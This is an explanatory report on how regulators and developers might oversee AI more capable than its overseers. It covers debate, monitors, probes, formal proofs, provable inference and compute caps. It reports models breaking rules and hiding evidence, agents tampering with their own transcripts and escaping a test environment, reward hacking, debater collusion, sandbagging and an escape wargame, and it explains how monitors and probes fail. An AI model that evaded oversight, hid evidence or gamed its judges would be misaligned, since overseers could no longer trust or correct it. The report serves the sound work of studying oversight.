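If the same person or parent company controls all the accounts, identity checks can link them, and the AI company can add up the flags. The remote-access rule uses this approach for chips. It treats a subsidiary according to its ultimate parent, and it counts data centres together if they operate as one network.

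Identity checks can't link accounts that belong to 20 different people. Somebody then has to notice that the questions fit together, which is difficult if each looks innocent and a capable model planned the split. If the accounts are spread across several AI companies, no single company sees the whole project. A law could let the companies pool their records, as American banks may do when they suspect money laundering. Ansari cautions that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled how much monitoring privacy law allows.

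### When there is no customer

Developers use their most advanced models internally before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. No customer applies for access to a model used internally, so KYC rules have no one to check. This gap appears in Ansari's ratings, where 45 of the 60 that concern a malicious developer are "not applicable" because most of the controls begin only when a model goes into service.

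When only employees have access to a model, the company already knows who its users are. This was the case at Anthropic when early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and hid the evidence. More thorough identity checks would have changed nothing, because the model, not the staff, broke the rules.

A company can apply part of the same idea to the model by giving each agent its own login and narrow permissions, and recording what it does under that login. This works without anyone understanding the agent's plans, as long as the agent can't get another login. But someone still has to read the records and recognise a harmful action among thousands of ordinary ones, which again requires judgement.

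The June directive did apply inside the company, since it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from both models. It limited which employees could instruct the models, but not what the models could do for employees who still had access.

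## Can AI evaluators and internal inspection close the gap?

A large company's AI agents do more in a day than people can review, so developers increasingly use other AI systems to review it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. A regulator could also use AI to grade tests, search incident logs or check a company's documents.

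This is one form of scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let weaker supervisors, often helped by AI, supervise stronger systems. These methods depend on work being easier to check than to produce. If it is, overseers with the right help can be somewhat less capable than a model and still catch its mistakes.

### Two debaters and a judge

The best-known of these methods is debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018. Two equally strong systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which is right. Suppose one model claims that a program is safe to install, and the judge can't review its 10,000 lines of code. An opposing model trained to win the debate can point to the one line that leaks a password, so the judge only has to understand that line.

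Debate fails if the judge can't follow the decisive point, or if false claims are as easy to defend as true ones. A dishonest debater might also make an argument so long and complicated that the opponent can't show the judge where it goes wrong.

Overseers could also build a chain of AI evaluators. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and if the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted checker for the next. No checker has to evaluate a model far more capable than itself.

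### Four games against a stronger opponent

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and model grows. Language models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent.

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly killing them. In the second game, debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponents. In the third, the opponent hides a flaw, called a backdoor, in a working program, and the overseer inspects the code. The fourth is a wargame in which an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months. A monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

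The researchers turned the results into ratings like those of chess players. If the opponent's rating in a game is higher than the overseer's by some gap, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time. Its chance of winning falls to 24% when it is 200 points behind, about 9% at 400 points, and 1% at 800.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They propose that skill at the game depends on general ability in three phases. Below some level of general ability, a player is so bad at the game that small improvements in general ability make no difference. Above that level, skill rises steadily with general ability until the player has mastered the game, after which further ability adds nothing.

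One test of this used a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who goes first and always brings the count to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Overseers would like every check to work this way, because even a more capable model can't gain an advantage over a checker that plays perfectly, but few tasks that matter for safety are so easy to master.

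### When does a chain help?

A chain of checks succeeds only if every check succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the separate chances. Suppose an overseer would have a 300-point advantage in some game against a model of equal general ability, and every point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. If the model is 600 points more capable than the overseer, an overseer checking it in a single step is 300 points behind and has a 15% chance. With two evenly spaced models in between, each checker is 100 points ahead of the model it checks and has a 64% chance, so all three checks succeed about 26% of the time. A fourth step would lower this to 24%.

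If the game favours neither side, the chain lowers the chance of success. A single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, but two 200-point steps both succeed only about 6% of the time.

Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each of their games when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Chance that oversight succeeds |
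|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge; the debaters' results barely change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | The villagers, though the killer gains too | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | The saboteur | 10.0% |
| Wargame | The monitor; the escaping AI's results barely change | 9.4% |

The wargame figure is close to the formula's 9% only by coincidence, because the table is about a gap in general ability and the formula is about a gap in skill at the game.

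Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, so it doesn't show that debate is much safer than the other three games, where a player acting at random almost never wins. The backdoor game gets harder for the overseer as models improve, because ability helps the saboteur more than the overseer. In the wargame, greater ability barely helps the AI trying to escape, so the low figure must come mainly from a first monitor that was already badly outmatched, a weakness that later monitors in a chain can't make up for.

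The real chances could be higher or lower. Engels and colleagues tested only single rounds and calculated the results for chains by assuming that success at one step doesn't affect the next. If one undetected flaw made later flaws harder to find, a real chain would do worse. The calculation also assumes that a model that loses a game to its overseer is fit to oversee the next model, and a game of Mafia is weak evidence for that.

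The opponent models were also following the researchers' instructions to deceive, and role-playing an escape is quite different from escaping. Many of their backdoors would have been obvious to a human reader. More capable models didn't hide backdoors better, but they were more likely to write ones that worked. The figures are therefore most useful for comparing kinds of oversight, and are a poor guide to how often overseers of current models would fail.

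### Debate with newer models

Researchers have since tried debate with stronger models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half the human judges started with the wrong idea about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Advice from a single AI, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, didn't help them.

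That is an improvement, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so they did only slightly better than chance. Groups of human judges did better, reaching 65.3% accuracy when the researchers weighted their votes.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges had less room to improve than the human judges did. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help, and in panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

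*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such uneven results. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of that model criticises the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. It raised the judges' score, which gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

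In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an overseer can test a debate before relying on it by measuring whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so a single critique may be enough.

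Debate can also protect a judge from a model that is learning to fool it. Developers often train a model by having another AI grade its answers, and the model may learn to earn high grades without doing the task well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

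But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer arguments, and in early experiments it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a complicated flaw. They noticed the problem because they had the right answers to compare with, a check that would be unavailable to an overseer who needed debate because nobody knew the answers.

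Debate requires less ability from the overseer, who only has to check flaws that a critic has found. The critic must still be strong enough to find them, and for a frontier model that probably means using another frontier model.

### Trusting the checker

A critic or monitor is useful only if it reports what it finds. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that people will have little choice but to rely on AI for protection, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. But developers train their systems in broadly similar ways. If that training gives a model reasons to undermine human control, the model checking it may have the same reasons, and the two might cooperate. Engels and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in debate, where two advanced debaters could collude to deceive the judge.

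The blog also considers a case in which one company pulls so far ahead that no outside model can check its best model. People might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The leading companies have been only months apart, so this forecast is about a much faster race. But such a lead would turn a technical problem into a political one, because the regulator would depend on the company it regulates.

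An overseer can use an older model with a longer track record as the checker, but a weaker checker will miss more flaws. As with AI red-teamers, it's safer to rely on flaws the checker can demonstrate, such as an input that crashes a program, than on its report that it found none.

### Shared mistakes

An honest checker can still miss a flaw because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. If a model gets 10% of its tasks wrong and the checker misses one error in ten, 1% of the tasks contain an undetected error. If the two models share so many blind spots that the checker misses half the errors, the figure rises to 5%.

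AI judges seem to favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* had nine models judge other models' answers to thousands of exam questions without an answer key. The researchers measured how much each judge agreed with the model it was judging, beyond the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so only agreement above that level suggests a real resemblance. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged.

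In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's exam answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the exam, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A regulator who relied on this judge would have ranked the two models in the wrong order and greatly overestimated both.

Even judges from different companies tend to share errors, so a regulator would do better to measure the overlap on questions with known answers and choose the judge whose errors overlap least. It is harder to know whether the difference would persist on questions that nobody can answer.

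### Can people tell whether the checker works?

To test a monitor, developers need examples of the harmful behaviour it should catch. Before a release they have no real ones, so they create their own. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. A developer could honestly report the lower figure and still give a mistaken impression of safety.

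Nobody has a good way to show that made-up attacks resemble the ones a monitor will face in use, especially when the attacker is a model more capable than the testers.

People also need enough skill to question what an AI checker tells them, and they may lose that skill if they stop doing the work themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots trusted a faulty automated system. In some scenarios they made errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information needed to catch the fault in front of them. The article also gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

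The EU's AI Act requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to stay alert to the tendency to over-trust machines. Even if a law gives overseers the power to stop a system, it can't ensure that they will know when to do so.

The article relies on evidence from aviation and plausible examples rather than measurements of people who oversee AI, so it's unclear how fast their skills fade. Its main remedy is still sensible. It recommends that staff regularly do the work without AI, as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. An agency could fund this practice and test whether its reviewers catch planted errors. But practice only maintains the skills people already have, so it won't help with a model that has already surpassed the best human experts.

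### Reading the model's internals

White-box methods examine a model's internal computations as well as its outputs. They appeal to overseers because a model that can tailor its outputs may have less control over those computations.

As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small program that uses these numbers to detect harmful text. To build one, researchers label examples as harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activations. The simplest probe learns a weight for each number, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text. Running a probe takes very little extra computing because the model has already done most of the work.

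Google uses probes in Gemini to detect people asking for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that their best probes performed about as well as a language model checking the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In the most accurate arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model.

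The second stage matters because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, it raises about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

Early versions of the probes did badly on long documents because they averaged the scores of all the tokens. If 20 suspicious tokens score 10 each and the other 19,980 score zero, the average is only 0.01, and the probe misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues fixed much of this by using the highest scores instead. They had less success against attackers who kept adjusting their requests until one got through.

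*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe, built for Reflection AI's model Beam, that follows the whole conversation, including what the model does. In tests, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on Beam and counted every flagged attack as blocked. The attacks' success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

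The probe learned what counts as harmful entirely from another AI's labels. If that AI consistently misjudged some kind of attack, the probe would learn the same mistake. Reading a model's internals doesn't require an overseer more capable than the model, but a person or an AI still has to recognise the bad behaviour when labelling the examples.

### A promising but immature backstop

Both of these probes look for misuse, which people understand fairly well. Overseers also want to know whether a model is lying, sandbagging or hiding a goal of its own, but the tools are much less reliable for that. In the British auditing game, odd habits in harmless models set off the deception probes. *Rogue AI agents*, an essay on monitoring, discusses other work by the institute in which such probes did well at first but worse on larger models and harder tasks.

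Companies differ in how far they use these methods. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity to find out whether they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI has relied much more on its models' written reasoning. A September commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that OpenAI used no other white-box techniques for GPT-6 Astra and was investing in alternatives.

The UK institute considers white-box methods a promising backstop, but they can't yet make up for losses in monitorability elsewhere. Simple probes have begun to appear in products, as Taylor explains, but more advanced tools remain experimental, and developers can't yet rely on them for most safety-critical decisions. The need for a backstop is growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening,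 some faster than the institute expected.

The investigation of July's break-in at Hugging Face shows how far practice lags behind. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what OpenAI's agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found some successful tampering, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of those it evaluated. Internal activity might have provided a separate check, but the investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and as far as the published reports show, nobody examined its internals.

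Access to the model would have solved only part of this. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies models' internals, as saying in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". The team meant large models that act as agents in complicated settings and reason at length, which fairly describes the July incident.

### When a probe finds nothing

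When a probe raises no alarm, the model may be harmless, or it may be doing something harmful whose internal pattern differs from the one the probe learned to detect. Beam's 93.1% is a detection rate for attacks like those in the test. Nobody can calculate such a rate for hidden goals in frontier models, because nobody has a reliable collection of real examples. Researchers usually build probes using models they have trained to deceive, but a model that learned deception by itself might represent it differently.

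A lie detector would also miss flaws that the model isn't lying about. Taylor notes that flaws are usually much harder to catch when the model isn't aware of them. One example is a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a rare trigger appears. Until then, there may be no deceptive activity for a probe to find.

Further training may also change how a model represents an idea, so a probe that once detected a behaviour could later miss it. Developers could also make a probe unreliable by penalising the model in training when the probe flags it, just as they can make written reasoning unreliable by penalising what it reveals. The institute therefore recommends keeping some of the most informative signals out of training.

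Overseers can test a probe by planting known flaws in copies of the model, but this requires access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access because models increasingly recognise tests. A legislature could require developers to provide it. An outside evaluator could then build its own probes and keep them secret from the developer, so that nobody could train a model to evade them, even by accident.

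## Can regulators demand proofs they can check?

When a probe or an AI judge finds no problem, it may still have missed one. But anyone who can check the steps of a mathematical proof can rely on its conclusion, however clever or dishonest the prover. If companies could prove that their models were safe, it would matter much less that a model was more capable than its overseer.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

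Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. If someone gives them 89 and 97, they can confirm the answer with one multiplication, however clever or dishonest that person is.

Formal proofs work the same way. The author writes every step in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this suits language models because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

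A checker who accepts a tiny risk of error can sometimes work much faster. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to do this when checking the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying matrices is most of what a computer does when it runs a language model.

Suppose a prover multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims the product is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The checker sets each entry of a short list r to 0 or 1 by coin toss, then compares A(Br) with Cr instead of redoing the multiplication. If C were right, the two would always match.

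| Random list r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses the error |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Catches it |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Catches it |

One round catches this error half the time, and it catches any other error at least half the time. For any wrong entry, the possible lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position matching the entry's column. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the entry's row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can be zero for at most one list in each pair. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about six billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the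 ordinary method.

The checker has to choose r after the prover has committed to an answer. Otherwise, a cheating prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could hide the error in the second column.

In the 1980s, researchers extended this idea to conversations, called interactive proofs, in which the checker asks the prover unpredictable questions. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind checker that two balls have different colours. The checker hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the checker can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference. Building on other researchers' work, Adi Shamir proved in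 1990 that a checker with little time can confirm the answer to any problem that a computer could solve in a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. AI debate draws on this result.

The prover may need enormous computing power, though, and the claim has to be exact. The prover also has to try to convince the checker, so interactive proofs don't expose sandbagging.

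### What AI can prove in late 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof, published in 1995, took months to check. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result, because the theorem takes one line to state and Lean checks the proof.

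Software is closer to what regulators care about. Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A program that passes may still crash on an input that wasn't tried, just as a model that fails a capability test may still have the capability. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification startup, in which Claude turned existing fuzz tests into statements about every possible input up to a set size, and then proved them.

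The proofs cover 239 test programs built from 123 open-source libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that, for any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one thread of execution. They don't rule out other kinds of bug, or crashes in parts of a library that the test program never uses. They also don't cover programs that load shared code as they run, or hardware faults, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

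Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and fixed some of them before finishing the proofs. Some proofs therefore apply to a repaired version of a library rather than the one people already had installed.

Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported what the two organisations believe is the first published machine-checked proof covering a Linux process that runs an x86 program from start to finish.

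This work used to be very slow. Experts spent years on seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code. Claude's project took a few weeks and, by OpenNET's count, produced about 180 million lines of proof. Demand has grown too. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) points out that people understand programs less well when AI agents write them, so they need another way to know that the programs work.

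### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement, called the specification, means what people intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system translated the claim into Lean but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable.

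Such failures are common. In another study Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. When models wrote specifications for programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. When frontier models wrote formal descriptions of real software, they scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

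Proofs that regulators can check still depend on the overseer's ability, but less so. Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving. A model more capable than its overseer might find a loophole in the statement that the overseer can't see. But the overseer has far less to read than someone checking the proof by hand, which for one of Claude's no-crash proofs would mean reading roughly 600,000 lines. The property being proved fits in a sentence.

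The definitions behind that sentence are much longer, because they describe a processor and an operating system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that a mistake in any of them could undermine the whole proof. Earlier landmark projects such as seL4 earned trust partly because experts reviewed and built on them for years, and even these had bugs. By Keles's rough guess, AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, so reviewers can't give each piece the same attention.

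Overseers can test some definitions against reality. As part of the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a written account of how Python behaves. To check that account, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known oddities.

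The checker can also have flaws. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a bug in a library for OpenVM, a system that proves a program ran correctly. A dishonest prover could have used the bug to pass off false equations as true in any program that relied on the library. The developers have fixed the bug. A more capable prover is more likely to find such a bug, so a weak overseer is safest with a checker that is small, public and old enough for many people to have attacked it. Running a second checker written by different people would also help.

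### From software to behaviour

A regulator would most like a proof that a model will not cause harm, but nobody has a specification for that. Even a narrower rule is hard to specify. Suppose a developer wants to prove that its model never explains how to make a nerve agent. A list of forbidden sentences would miss paraphrases. The developer could instead forbid any answer that a certain classifier flags, but then the proof would show only that the model never gives such an answer, and the model could still give harmful answers that the classifier misses.

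It is also hard to prove things about large networks, even when the property is exact. Programmers write software with reasons that a proof can follow, such as checking the length of a message before copying it. Training produces a model's weights, and nobody can read off similar reasons from billions of them. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of possible inputs, since Claude's proofs covered every file under 64 MB. In 2017, Stanford researchers proved simple properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but those networks had 300 units each.

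In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed the most ambitious plan for overcoming these problems. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification within that world model. They argued that AI could soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that society already holds to high standards, so above some level of risk, developers should have to supply the guarantee instead of regulators having to find the danger.

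The plan suits a system with a narrow job. For software that controls a water pump, engineers can write equations for flow and pressure and prove that the software never lets the pressure exceed a set maximum. The proof could still fail in practice if the equations assumed a sound pipe and the pipe had corroded. Critics doubt that anyone could build an adequate world model for a general-purpose system. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what millions of readers might do with the chatbot's answers. Keles similarly compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify exactly, and the parts of ordinary software closest to the user to the car's seat, for which there is no formula.

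Of the three parts, the verifier has advanced most since 2024. Models now write proofs on a scale that would have taken human experts lifetimes. But these proofs cover mathematics and conventional software, and none of the projects described here proves how a frontier model will behave. The main obstacles are still world models and specifications for open-ended behaviour.

Developers could instead prove properties of the software that confines a model. If the flaw that let OpenAI's models out of their test environment in July was a memory error, a proof like Claude's might have exposed it beforehand. Such a proof wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's incidents, where people had left the internet connection open by mistake, unless someone had thought to specify the connection as well as the code.

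### Proving which model answered

Some useful claims about AI are narrow enough to prove with cryptography. A company might have a cautious model tested and then sell a bolder one, or quietly replace an expensive model with a cheap one. Customers and regulators can't reliably detect either swap from the model's answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem.

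The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that matches only one set of weights. For each reply, it then produces a proof that the reply came from a model with those weights. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, so the company can keep them secret. An official can check the proof on an ordinary computer without understanding how the model works.

Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. These are the main costs:

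| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | 70 to 95 times the chip time of running the model normally |
| Storing or sending a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds, without a specialised chip |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds for the same amount when it batches requests. But Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it can't yet handle more than 1,024 tokens per request. That is less than a typical magazine article, and far too little for an agent that works for hours.

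A regulator could demand proofs for a random sample of past replies instead of every reply, because FlashProve creates proofs after the model has answered. If a company had used the wrong model for 1% of replies, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Proving one reply in every thousand would add only 7% to 10% to the company's computing costs. As in Freivalds's test, the company mustn't know in advance which replies the regulator will pick.

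FlashProve is still a prototype. Claude helped build it, and the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean because people may struggle to audit Claude's choices. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) notes that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly, and that someone has to compare the Lean statements by hand. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. This matters less because a sound checker rejects false proofs whatever program made them, but a flaw in that program could still leak information about the weights.

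FlashProve would catch a company that tested one model and sold another, but not a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because the same weights would produce both sets of answers. A proof about the weights also doesn't show that the filters around the model were switched on, or what the company's other chips were doing, which hardware-based verification would have to check.

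### What a regulator could ask for

| Regulator's question | What a developer could prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public getting the model that testers examined? | The same weights produced both sets of replies | Whether the model behaves the same way in both settings |
| Did the company run the test it promised? | These weights gave these answers to these questions | Whether the test could reveal the danger |
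| Could a malformed file crash the software confining an agent? | No file up to a set size can do so | Faulty hardware, wrong settings and other kinds of flaw |
| Can an agent pay someone it shouldn't? | The payment software accepts only listed accounts | Whether the right accounts are on the list |
| Could the model help someone make a weapon? | Nothing adequate, without a definition of help | The whole question |
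| Is the model hiding an ability or a goal? | Nothing, with current methods | The whole question |

A law that simply required developers to prove their models safe would either block every frontier model or lead developers to prove something easier than safety. Keles suggests dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and always naming the property proved and everything the proof assumes. A regulator could require this, and could also write the specification itself or have an independent body write it. California and Illinois let each company write the safety framework it must follow. If companies also wrote their own formal specifications, a company could comply with the law by giving a valid proof of a trivial claim.

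## Which limits work without understanding the model?

An overseer can limit a model without a formal specification of safe behaviour, which nobody can yet write. A government can forbid training runs above a certain size, and a company can cut a model off from the internet, without understanding the model's reasoning. These rules limit what goes into a model, what it can reach or how fast it spreads, so an overseer can check them with simple external measurements.

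### Counting a training run

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The American state laws on frontier models start at 10^26.

An official can estimate the number of operations used to train a model in two ways. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 3.6 × 10^25. The official can also multiply the number of chips by their useful speed and running time. If 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25. The chips also draw roughly 10 megawatts, which shows up on the electricity bill. The official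 needs only arithmetic to compare these records, and a developer hiding the run would have to falsify all of them consistently.

According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), regulators use compute as a proxy for ability because they can measure it, detect it and deny it to people, and because few companies make the chips.

Current laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers must test their models, write safety frameworks or report incidents, but they don't forbid training above those thresholds. These duties again require a capable overseer. A cap bans larger training runs outright, so it doesn't depend on a later test. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according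 to the research group Epoch AI. That is about 500 times the strictest cap.

### Finding the chips

To enforce a cap, governments have to track new chips, find existing ones and check that known chips aren't being used to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is manageable because the supply chain is narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

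Finding existing chips is harder. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. One image classifier found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. The table combines the paper's findings on visibility with the time each site would need to reach two possible caps, assuming the same chip speed as before.

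| H100 chips | How the site looks from outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 29 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 10 months |

A hidden container could break a cap of 10^24 within a year, so a cap of 10^25 is much easier to enforce. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that hid a site could probably defeat some of these methods even if the site held 10,000 chips.

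### Asking a chip where it is

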